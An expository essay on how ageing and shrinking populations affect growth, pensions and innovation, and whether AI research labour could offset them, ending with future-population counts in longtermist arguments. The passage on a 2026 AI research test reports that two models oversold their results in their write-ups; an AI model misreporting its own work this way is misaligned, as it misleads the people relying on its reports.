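| | UN, aged 15–64 in 2050 (millions) | People over 65 per 100 of them | IHME, aged 20–64 in 2100 (millions) | UN, aged 20–64 in 2100 (millions, estimate) |
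|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6,100 | 26 | 4,700 | 5,500 |
| China | 760 | 52 | 360 | 310 |
| India | 1,140 | 22 | 580 | 800 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,300 | 8 | 1,800 | 1,900 |

China's workforce shrinks by more than half between 2050 and 2100 in either projection. India's could fall by about a third or by half, depending on where its fertility settles. Sub-Saharan Africa's workforce grows in both projections. Lam, Leibbrandt and Allen (2019) found in *The Demography of the Labor Force in Sub-Saharan Africa* that the region would account for almost all of the 1.4 billion working-age people the world was then expected to add between 2020 and 2100. The UN has since cut its projection for the region, so the increase is probably smaller.

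IHME's forecast implies about 50 people over 65 for every 100 of working age worldwide in 2100. The UN's figures suggest a lower ratio of about 38 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 18 to 64 in the late 2070s, when the UN projects about 2.2 billion people aged 65 or over and the same number under 18, out of roughly 10.2 billion.

Population ageing is furthest along in rich countries. The 38 mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had an average of 22 people aged 65 or over per 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000, and have 33 now, according to the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025), which projects 52 in 2050. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* projects an average of 68 in 2084, and ratios of 80 in Japan and 84.5 in South Korea as early as 2054.

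Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025), in a chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook*, project that the OECD's working-age population will shrink by 8 per cent between 2023 and 2060. They project a fall of more than 30 per cent in a quarter of the member countries, including 46 per cent in South Korea, but growth in Australia, Canada, Israel and Mexico.

### What ageing does to income

The OECD chapter calculates the effect of ageing on living standards with an identity:

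GDP per person = GDP per worker × (workers ÷ population)

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Bassanini and colleagues assume that GDP per worker keeps growing as it did from 2006 to 2019, and that people of each age and sex enter and leave jobs at today's rates. Under these assumptions, the share of the population in work falls from 48.1 per cent in 2023 to 46.2 per cent in 2060, and growth in GDP per person slows from 1.0 to 0.6 per cent a year. By 2060 people in the OECD would be 14 per cent poorer than if the supply of labour had kept growing at its old pace.

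Most of that slowdown, about 0.3 points, occurs because the share of people in work was rising before 2019, as more women and older people took jobs, and will no longer rise. The fall in that share from 48.1 to 46.2 per cent lowers growth by about 0.1 points a year, which accounts for the remaining quarter. Under these assumptions, GDP per worker grows by about 0.7 per cent a year throughout.

*The Wealth of Working Nations*, a 2023 working paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao, divides GDP by the number of working-age adults instead of the whole population. From 1998 to 2019, output per working-age adult grew by 31.9 per cent in Japan and 29.5 per cent in the United States, even though Japan's economy had a reputation for stagnation. A standard growth model using each country's own working-age population reproduced the path of most of the rich countries in the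 study. This evidence suggests that ageing makes a country poorer mainly by reducing the number of workers per person, while each worker's productivity keeps growing at about the usual rate.

The comparison slightly overstates Japan's performance, because about one Japanese worker in eight was over 64 by 2019, and those workers add to output but are not counted in the denominator. The OECD chapter also lists ways in which ageing could slow productivity, such as fewer new firms, less movement between jobs and more spending on care, where productivity grows slowly. It finds no agreement on whether these outweigh the effects that could raise productivity, such as extra saving and a stronger incentive to automate.

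Bassanini and colleagues estimate that even a return to replacement fertility by 2035 would have little effect on GDP per person by 2060, because children consume for about 20 years before they start work. They estimate that closing the employment gap between men and women would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Achieving two-thirds of the gains they consider possible, on ambitious assumptions, from women, older workers and migrants would bring growth back to 0.9 per cent. These gains can happen only once, because when women work as much as men, for example, there is no gap left to close.

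### Do ageing countries automate more?

In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tested whether ageing encourages automation. Across about 60 countries, they compared the number of industrial robots installed between 1993 and 2014 with ageing, measured as the change in the ratio of workers over 55 to workers aged 21 to 55. Prosperity could affect both, for example by attracting young migrants, so they also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which later economic conditions could not have influenced.

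Countries that aged faster installed more robots. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ageing ratio was associated with 0.9 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3 over the period. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 per cent of the differences between countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation is that middle-aged people do most manual factory work, so firms look for machines when those workers become scarce.

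This result implies that a loss of workers partly corrects itself, at least in manufacturing. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, because robots are concentrated in a few industries, such as cars and electronics, while an ageing population mostly needs more nurses and carers. An AI system that writes reports or software does not replace a retiring care worker, although it might free an office worker to retrain as one.

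### What AI might add

Ageing costs the OECD about 0.4 points of annual growth in GDP per person, so this is the amount by which AI would have to raise productivity growth to cancel it. Estimates of AI's effect lie on both sides of that figure. Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), used a short formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks that firms hand to AI × average cost saving on those tasks

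He put the share at 4.6 per cent over ten years and the saving at 14.4 per cent, which gives 0.66 per cent in total, or less than 0.07 points a year. That would offset about a sixth of the loss from ageing. Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and co-workers at the OECD estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in the most exposed of the large rich economies, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. They expected gains up to 50 per cent smaller in several others.

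The estimates differ largely because they assume different shares of tasks done by AI. If firms handed 30 per cent of tasks to AI and saved 30 per cent on each, the same formula would give 9 per cent over ten years, or about 0.9 points a year. Acemoglu took his cost savings from experiments with early chatbots. AI systems can now do much longer pieces of work, so both of his inputs look too low for what the technology can do, although firms may still be slow to use it.

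Bassanini and colleagues doubt that AI and automation alone will offset the effect of ageing on growth. They point out that the computers and networks of the 1990s raised productivity growth for a couple of decades in only a few countries, and did not stop its decline in much of Asia and continental Europe. Their doubt is better founded for countries like South Korea and Italy, which have much more growth to make up and cannot count on AI gains as large as those estimated for the United States. They expect ageing to leave US growth about unchanged, and the estimated gains from AI there are among the largest.

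Early evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found from US payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations were not affected. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found that chatbots had changed earnings and hours by at most 1 per cent. Both studies cover the period before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own, so they are a weak guide to the 2040s. But the American result suggests that AI is poorly suited to filling the shortages caused by ageing, because the jobs at risk belong to people entering the workforce while the shortages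 come from people leaving it.

### Fewer workers or better AI?

AI could make up for missing workers without doing most of the work. If the workforce shrinks by 24 per cent, as in China by 2050, and AI does 24 per cent of the work, the remaining people can do the rest and output stays the same. By 2060, AI would need to do 8 per cent of the work in the OECD as a whole and 46 per cent in South Korea. This assumes that people can move to whichever jobs AI can't do, and that nothing else raises productivity.

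The next example compares the two influences on output between 2026 and 2050. It uses the sum

growth of output = growth of workers + growth of output per worker

- In the slow case, the number of workers falls by 0.2 per cent a year and the population by 0.1 per cent, roughly as in the OECD.
- In the fast case, workers fall by 1.0 per cent a year and the population by 0.5 per cent, roughly as in China.
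- Output per worker grows by 0.7 per cent a year without AI. Weak AI adds 0.1 points, a little above Acemoglu's estimate, and strong AI adds 1.3 points, the top of the OECD economists' range.

| 2026 = 100 | Total output in 2050 | Output per person in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow loss of workers, weak AI | 115 | 118 |
| Slow loss of workers, strong AI | 153 | 157 |
| Fast loss of workers, weak AI | 95 | 107 |
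| Fast loss of workers, strong AI | 127 | 143 |

Strong AI adds 32 to 38 points to total output, while a slower loss of workers adds 20 to 26. The gap is wider for output per person, where AI adds 36 to 39 points and a slower loss of workers adds 11 to 14, because a country that loses workers quickly also has fewer people to share the output. Demography therefore matters more to a government concerned with the size of its economy, for example because of military spending, than to one concerned with living standards.

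The ranking depends on the range of AI effects. If strong AI added only 0.5 points a year instead of 1.3, a slower loss of workers would matter more for total output, and the two would matter equally for output per person. The range for workers is unlikely to change much, because nearly all the workers of 2050 are already alive, whereas AI's contribution could be below or far above the figures used here. The loss of workers and the effect of AI are also not independent. If Acemoglu and Restrepo's result carries over from robots to AI, countries that lose workers quickly will tend to adopt more AI, so fast loss and weak AI would be less likely to occur together.

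### Who pays the pensions?

Higher output doesn't automatically pay for more pensioners, since many countries finance pensions through contributions from wages. In a simple system that pays today's pensions from today's wages,

contribution rate = (pensioners ÷ workers) × (average pension ÷ average wage)

The OECD puts the number of people over 65 per 100 people of working age at 33 in 2025 and 52 in 2050. If everyone of working age worked, everyone over 65 drew a pension, and the average pension were half the average wage, pensions would require 16.5 per cent of wages in 2025 and 26 per cent in 2050. Later retirement would lower the 2050 figure and unemployment would raise it.

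An AI system earns no wages and pays no contributions. It adds money to the pension system only if it raises people's wages, or if the government taxes the resulting profits or spending. In the country above with a fast loss of workers and strong AI, output rises from 100 to 127. Suppose wages are 60 per cent of output at the start, and the government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of profits and other income from capital.

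| | 2026 | 2050, wages still 60% of output | 2050, wages 45% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 127 | 127 |
| Revenue from wages | 18.0 | 22.9 | 17.1 |
| Revenue from capital | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Total revenue | 24.0 | 30.5 | 27.6 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24.0% | 24.0% | 21.7% |

If wages keep their share, revenue grows as fast as output. If AI lowers the share to 45 per cent, revenue falls by more than 2 per cent of output, even though the country is much richer. The OECD (2025) expects annual public spending on pensions and health to be 3 per cent of GDP higher in 2060, so the two changes together would leave a gap of more than 5 per cent of GDP.

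A government could close that gap by taxing capital income at a higher rate. In the example, a rate of about 19 per cent instead of 15 would bring revenue back to 24 per cent of output. It could also rely more on consumption taxes, which pensioners and shareholders pay too. But companies can move profits between countries more easily than workers can move, and the AI systems' owners may live elsewhere. GDP counts income earned by foreigners, as Bassanini and colleagues point out, so a country's output could grow through AI while much of the income went abroad.

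Linking pensions to wages would limit the cost without a new tax. If wages grew slowly, pensions would too, and the contribution rate would depend only on the number of pensioners per worker. Pensioners, like workers, would then fall behind the people who own the machines.

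## Does economic growth stop if the population shrinks?

In models where people are the only source of new ideas, income per person eventually stops growing if the population shrinks for ever, although growth takes a century or more to fade. The estimates of output in 2050 are based on the assumption that output per worker will rise by at least 0.7 per cent a year, whatever the size of the population. That is a reasonable simplification for a few decades, but beyond 2100 it matters whether that growth depends on population.

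### From people to ideas to income

A second tractor helps a farmer less than the first, and a tenth hardly helps at all, so more machines alone cannot raise income for ever. Ideas are different because any number of people can use the same one at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. If someone in a town of 1,000 workers finds a way to make everybody 1 per cent more productive, output rises as much as if the town had 10 more workers. In a country of 10 million workers, the same idea adds as much output as 100,000 more workers would. A large population also has more people who might have such an idea.

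Older growth models, such as Robert Solow's from 1956, took the pace of technological progress as given. In them, a smaller population meant a smaller economy, but not slower long-run growth in income per person. Since about 1990 economists have also used models in which people produce the ideas behind that progress, but these usually assumed a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) worked out what such models imply when the population shrinks. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, in an abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, also highlight slow growth as an economic consequence of low fertility.

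### Jones's model

The model has three equations:

income per person = A^σ

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

- A is the stock of ideas, and σ is how strongly ideas raise income. With σ at 1, income per person rises in step with A.
- N is the population, which starts at N₀ and falls at the rate η. Jones counts everybody as a possible source of ideas.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. At 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast. Below 1, some of them repeat each other's work.
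- β is how much harder ideas become to find as the stock grows. At 0 they get no harder. At 3, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate to an eighth if the population stays the same.
- α is a constant that sets the scale.

The ceiling on A follows in five steps.

1. Put the third equation into the second. The growth rate of A is then α × N₀^λ × e^(−ληt) × A^(−β).
2. Multiply both sides by β × A^β. The left side becomes the yearly change in A^β, and the right side is β × α × N₀^λ × e^(−ληt), which no longer contains A.
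3. Add up those changes from today, when A is A₀, to year t. This gives A^β = A₀^β + (β × α × N₀^λ ÷ (λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt)).
4. Divide by A₀^β. Today's growth rate of ideas, g, is α × N₀^λ × A₀^(−β), so (A ÷ A₀)^β = 1 + (βg ÷ (λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt)).
5. Let t grow without limit. The last exponential shrinks to zero, and A approaches a ceiling A*:

A* ÷ A₀ = (1 + βg ÷ (λη))^(1/β)

Jones's equation for the long-run stock of ideas is the same, except that he writes g with subscripts to mark it as the starting rate. In what he calls the "Empty Planet" result, living standards level off while the population slowly vanishes.

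The ceiling exists because a population that shrinks at a steady rate does only a finite amount of research over all future time. If λ is 1 and the population falls by 0.5 per cent a year for ever, the total equals what today's population would do in 200 years (1 ÷ 0.005). A constant population keeps adding ideas without limit, though more and more slowly if β is above zero.

### How high is the ceiling?

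The table gives the ceiling on income per person as a multiple of today's level, with g at 1 per cent and λ at 1. By the rule of thumb, the population would shrink by about 0.5 per cent a year if the UN's world fertility rate for 2100 lasted, and by about 1 per cent a year if IHME's did.

| β | Population falls 0.1% a year | Falls 0.5% a year | Falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 22,000 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
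| 1 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Jones takes his values of β from case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that β is about 3 if λ is 1 and about 2 if λ is 0.75. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, these values imply a long-run income 60 to 90 per cent above today's.

There is a ceiling if η, the rate of population decline, is above zero, and none otherwise. The ceiling's height depends more on β than on η, at least for the values of β that Bloom and colleagues found. With β at 3, halving η from 1 to 0.5 per cent raises the ceiling only from 1.6 to 1.9. When β is near zero, it no longer matters more than η, and the same halving raises the ceiling from 2.7 to 7.4.

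Income also takes a long time to approach the ceiling. In the next table, β is still 3 and today's income per person is set to 1.

| Years from now | Population grows 0.5% a year | Constant | Falls 0.5% a year | Falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 4.08 | 2.52 | 1.87 | 1.58 |
| Ceiling | none | none | 1.91 | 1.59 |

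After 50 years, people in the growing population are only 7 per cent richer than people in the one that shrinks fastest, but after 500 years they are 2.6 times as rich. Over this century, therefore, the difficulty of finding new ideas matters much more than the number of people looking for them. Growth slows even in the first column, because with β at 3, steady growth of 1 per cent a year requires the number of people producing ideas to grow by 3 per cent a year. Rich countries managed something like this in the past by moving a rising share of their people into research.

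Jones writes that covering half the distance to the ceiling takes 85 to 133 years with a decline of 1 per cent a year. His formula gives those figures for a decline of 0.5 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, it gives about 49 to 73 years.

The model assumes that knowledge is never lost. Jones notes that if it were lost at a steady rate, living standards in a shrinking population would eventually fall instead of levelling off. He cites the economist Michael Kremer's observation that the technology of Tasmania's small population declined over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

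### Acting too late

In a second version of the model, people choose how many children to have. Parents consider the time children take and their wish for descendants, but not the ideas their children might contribute to everyone else. They therefore have fewer children than would be best for their descendants, and the population can shrink even though everyone would be better off if it grew.

A government that took into account the ideas extra children would produce could encourage larger families. If it started early enough, both population and income would grow without limit. If it started too late, the population would keep shrinking even under the best possible policy. This is because once the stock of ideas is large and the population small, one more child adds almost nothing to that stock, so this reason to encourage larger families disappears.

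The economist Sam Kortum questions whether this second outcome is bad. In slides also titled *The End of Economic Growth?* (Kortum 2022), he points out that the government in the model is indifferent between the two futures at the dividing line. He concludes that economists "may need to rethink our aversion to a slow-growth world". His objection is to how the model values the future and doesn't remove the ceiling.

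### Stagnation in macrostrategy

Macrostrategists worry about slow growth for a different reason. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that progress could stagnate because ideas get harder to find and because fertility falls as countries get richer. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, summarises the fear that stagnation might prolong a period of high existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Suppose humanity can already build very dangerous weapons but not reliable defences, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year until those defences exist. Humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe if the defences took 100 years to develop, but a 37 per cent chance if they took 1,000 years.

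The argument requires the yearly risk to stay high while progress is slow. If most of the danger comes from technologies not yet invented, stagnation would delay the danger as well as the defences. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical essay on MacAskill's book, describes his case as resting on stagnation being inevitable. Jones's model supports only the conditional claim that growth fades if the population shrinks for ever and only people can produce ideas. Jones says his results are not a forecast.

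Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, is more definite. In Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, he argues that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, so an economy that has shrunk to a tenth of its peak will innovate at no more than a tenth of its peak rate. Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* turns this into a formula. Hanson compares an economy that doubles every D years with one of the same starting size that halves every H years. Over T years the first produces a total proportional to D × (2^(T/D) − 1), and over all future time the second produces a total proportional to H. The two totals are equal when

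T = D × log₂(1 + H ÷ D)

T is therefore the number of years of normal growth that would produce as much innovation as the entire decline. Hanson assumes that the decline starts in 30 years and sets D at 23.9 years. Adding T to the 30 years gives 58, 73 and 92 years' worth of further innovation for halving times of 30, 60 and 120 years. He matches the 120-year halving time to a fertility rate of 1.68, but by the rule of thumb a population with that rate halves in about 93 years, which gives 85 years' worth.

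One reader replied that innovation in a smaller economy would slow but not stop, since people would still have ideas. Both "slow" and "stop" fit the mathematics, because some new ideas arrive every year but their total over all time is finite. Another reader thought that in the past, innovation mostly made population growth possible, rather than the reverse. To the extent that this is true, the historical link between the two exaggerates how much a shrinking population would slow progress. A third argued that progress should be measured per year of human life lived, so half as many people innovating at half the speed would lose nothing. That argument does not answer MacAskill's worry, because a yearly risk of catastrophe adds up over calendar time.

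In Hanson's forecast, growth continues despite the population decline if people develop cheap human-level AI before the decline goes too far, because machines can then replace the missing humans. He thought this would be "quite a challenge" in the time available, and in Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he calls it an "off chance". His default forecast there is a pause of several centuries, starting in about 40 years and ending when high-fertility groups such as the Amish have grown large.

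### Untapped talent, schooling and inherited machines

Only a small share of people do research, so the number of researchers can rise while the population falls. Kortum says the world uses little of the ingenuity it already has. In an abstract quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from inventing. If the share of people in research doubled while the population fell by 0.5 per cent a year, the number of researchers would take 139 years to fall back to today's level.

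Having more researchers would postpone and raise the ceiling, but not remove it. With β at 3 and a decline of 0.5 per cent a year, twice as many researchers at every date would lift the ceiling from 1.9 to about 2.4 times today's income, and four times as many would lift it to 2.9. Past growth depended heavily on one-off gains of this kind. For Our Posterity highlights a calculation in which temporary changes account for about 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly US growth since the 1950s. Many countries still have such gains to make, which could support growth over the next few decades, but each country can make them only once, so they cannot sustain growth in the long run.

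Better education has a similar limit. Jones considers whether rising skill per person could make up for having fewer people. People gain skill by spending time learning, at a rate that depends on the skill they already have. If each gain makes the next somewhat harder, as Jones thinks likely, skill levels off. For skill to grow exponentially, each generation would have to gain more from 16 years of schooling than the one before, indefinitely, and Jones finds no sign of this in data on individuals.

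A shrinking population also inherits machines and buildings from a larger one. Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida showed in 2017 that income per person can then rise indefinitely, because capital per person keeps growing. Jones replies that their model leaves out wear and tear. Capital per person rises without limit only if the population falls faster than capital wears out. Populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent a year or less, while capital wears out at 3 to 5 per cent a year or more.

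*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) gives a more optimistic result using a newer model of the same family. In that model, productivity and output can outpace a declining population if research raises productivity strongly enough. This conflicts with Jones less than it might seem, since income per person in his model also rises toward the ceiling.

The mildest reply is that growth will slow but that this won't be a disaster. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, expects less discrimination and more focus on innovation to extend the period of fast progress, after which the growth of living standards will probably decline. It sees "no reason to panic" about a world of ten billion people living sustainably with technology that still improves slowly. But the population in this scenario isn't shrinking, and Jones's model also puts no ceiling on living standards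 when the population is constant.

### Adding AI researchers

All these replies concern people, whose number still falls. AI labour, meaning work by AI systems that would otherwise need human researchers or workers, need not fall with it. Jones mentions the possibility in his conclusion but does not model it. The simplest way to do so is to add M, the amount of AI research labour measured in human equivalents, to the second equation:

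growth rate of A = α × (N + M)^λ × A^(−β)

Total research does not fall as long as M, the AI contribution measured in equivalent human researchers, rises each year by at least η × N, the number of human researchers lost that year. If there are 10 million researchers and their number falls by 0.5 per cent a year, AI must add the equivalent of 50,000 researchers in the first year and slightly fewer each year after that. Even if M never grows, the stock of ideas has no ceiling. AI systems equal to 100,000 researchers that ran for ever would keep adding ideas after the last human researcher had died, though very slowly.

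With β at 3, total research must grow by 3 per cent a year to keep ideas growing at a steady 1 per cent. This would be hard for a human population, but easy for AI if it could do all the research, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing many times faster than that.

For now AI can do only part of the job. Suppose that research consists of many tasks, that AI does a fraction a of them, and that

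total research = N^(1−a) × M^a

Total research then grows at a times the growth rate of AI labour, minus (1 − a) × η. The table gives the growth in AI labour needed when η is 0.5 per cent and β is 3.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI growth that keeps research level | AI growth that keeps ideas growing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% a year | 34.5% a year |
| 50% | 0.5% a year | 6.5% a year |
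| 90% | 0.06% a year | 3.4% a year |

In this version, AI therefore offsets a falling population even if it does only a tenth of the tasks. But the formula assumes that more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. If every project has a step that only a human can do, the benefit is limited. When AI does 90 per cent of the tasks at no cost, human researchers can move to the other 10 per cent, and total research rises at most tenfold. Income still has a ceiling, which rises from 1.9 to 3.9 times today's level if the population falls by 0.5 per cent a year.

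### When growth accelerates

Growth can speed up if ideas produce more researchers as well as better products. Suppose that AI does all the research and that a better stock of ideas makes AI systems more efficient, so that the same chips do the work of more researchers. If M rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A raises its growth rate by 41 per cent. With β at 3, each doubling cuts the growth rate to a quarter, so better software alone would not sustain it. Values differ between fields, and β for AI software may differ from the average for the whole economy.

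A second route works whatever the value of β, provided AI can do every job, in factories as well as in research. Suppose a unit of AI labour costs as much to build as it produces in five years, and a quarter of all output pays for building more. Leaving out wear and tear, the AI workforce and the economy then grow by 5 per cent a year without any new ideas. If ideas double what each unit produces and the cost of building one stays the same, growth rises to 10 per cent. A human workforce cannot grow this way, because a richer economy does not produce more people.

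Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, which would double the economy in under three years. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, shows that the models differ mainly in how completely AI can substitute for people in production and research. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the counterarguments, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but did not think high confidence was warranted.

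Even in theory, more automation may not always help growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models researchers who innovate by combining existing ideas, where combining more distant ideas advances knowledge more. In the model, AI makes ideas easier to combine and changes how much research firms do, but it also leads firms to combine ideas that are closer together. In the paper's simulation, growth eventually slows as AI takes over more tasks. This result depends on the chosen equations and numbers, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

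### How much research can AI do now?

The best recent evidence concerns research on AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training AI systems. Epoch AI compared their work with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

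GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Epoch AI adjusted for the slower training caused by the model's method. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, so chance variation made their methods look better than they were, and both oversold their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still did not fully match it, so the difficulty was in carrying out a known idea as well as in coming up with one. Owen and Bye add that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

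Other tests from 2026 show a similar division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. When the AI company Prime Intellect had many models try to improve the algorithms that train AI systems, the models differed greatly in skill, and the winning methods resembled existing ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

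The companies describe a larger role for their models. The Decoder, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of a smaller model's training on its own. It also reports that Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, with people making fewer than a tenth of the decisions about direction. These accounts are compatible with the outside tests, since most laboratory work is incremental. But the decisions people still make may include ones they can't yet hand over to models. If so, human researchers remain the bottleneck.

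None of this measures research in medicine, farming or energy, where researchers have to run physical experiments and wait for the results. A score of 15 per cent also doesn't mean that AI can do 15 per cent of research, because the test compared one training method with one successful paper. The tests suggest that AI research labour in 2026 is still closer to multiplying human effort than to replacing it.

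AI could become able to do research without people well before a falling population has much effect on ideas. The forecasts put the peak in world population between 2056 and the mid-2080s. In Jones's model, 50 years of decline after that at 0.5 per cent a year would leave income only about 2 per cent lower than if the population had stayed constant. Some effect may come sooner, because populations are already shrinking in Japan, China and parts of Europe, which do a large share of the world's research. Even so, Jones's ceiling would matter only if AI remained unable to do research without people for most of a century.

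## How many future people do arguments about extinction risk assume?

Published estimates of the number of future people start at about 100 trillion and go past 10⁵⁰, a 1 followed by 50 zeros. If fertility stays below replacement everywhere, the number is more like 20 to 40 billion. The difference matters to philosophers who argue that preventing human extinction, from AI or any other cause, should come before most other good causes. Their argument multiplies two numbers:

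expected lives gained = fall in the chance of extinction × number of future lives

This calculation is central to longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the far future deserve particular weight. It usually treats an extra good life as equally valuable regardless of when it occurs, so a very large number of future lives can make even a tiny reduction in extinction risk look extremely valuable.

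### The paths behind the large numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known calculation in 2013. According to Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Bostrom imagines a population of one billion living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point then gains 100 million lives on average. Bostrom called these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he reached 10⁵² lives. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a 2025 blog post defending the argument, quotes that number at the start.

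In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill take their scenarios from a report by Toby Newberry. MacAskill uses a different scenario in *What We Owe the Future*.

| Source | Assumed path | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1 billion people on Earth for 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| MacAskill | 10 billion people on Earth for 500 million years | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
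| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth | 10 billion lives a century for 1 million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Solar System | 10¹⁹ lives a century for 10 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Milky Way | 10²⁵ lives a century for 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Milky Way with digital minds | 10³⁴ lives a century for 10 trillion years | 10⁴⁵ |

Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate of the average number of future people across possible futures, with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ as cautious alternatives. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), expects Earth to stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves time for millions of generations. In a simple model in the appendix, he assigns the same value to every century that humanity survives.

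All these paths hold the population steady or let it grow until resources run short, and none is a demographic projection. Greaves and MacAskill support their Earth scenario with the UN's 2019 projections, which they read as showing a plateau near 11 billion, though the UN no longer projects a plateau. They mention in a footnote that the population might instead decline indefinitely.

### Adding up the births in a shrinking population

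If each generation is a fixed fraction R of the one before, and the first has B births, the total number of future births is

S = B + B × R + B × R² + …

Everything after the first term equals R × S, so S = B + R × S, which gives

S = B ÷ (1 − R)

About 134 million children are born each year, or roughly 4 billion per 30-year generation. If each generation is R times the size of the last, the total number of future people is about 13 billion at R = 0.7, 20 billion at 0.8 and 40 billion at 0.9. At R = 1 or above, the total has no limit. A total fertility rate of 1.9 would therefore mean about 42 billion future people, while a rate of 2.1 would mean as many as Earth can support for as long as humanity lasts.

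In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) did the calculation with a full cohort-component projection. They followed the UN's medium path to 2100 and then let every country converge on the same low fertility rate. The table compares their results with the formula, with R equal to the TFR divided by 2.1. Their totals combine their estimate that 120 billion people have been born so far with their percentages for the share of all births still to come.

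| Long-run TFR | R | Formula, billions | Geruso and Spears, billions | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 28 | 36 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 0.79 | 19 | 26 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 14 | 21 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 9 | 20 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 8 | 20 | 2270 |

The formula gives lower totals mainly because it applies the low rate immediately, while the UN's path includes roughly 10 billion births before 2100. Both methods put the total in the tens of billions. The 1.66 in the table was the US rate in 2020.

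If there will be 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's tiny reduction in extinction risk saves 300 future lives on average, instead of 100 million. The same reduction saves about 82 of the 8.2 billion people alive today, so it saves less than four times as many future lives as present ones.

### What a smaller future does to priorities

Greaves and MacAskill compare how many lives $100 can save when spent in different ways. They estimate that $100 spent on malaria bed nets saves 0.025 lives in the near future. The last column of the table shows their estimates recalculated for 30 billion future lives.

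| $100 spent on | Lives gained if the future holds 10²⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.00003 | 0.000000009 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 0.02 | 0.000006 |
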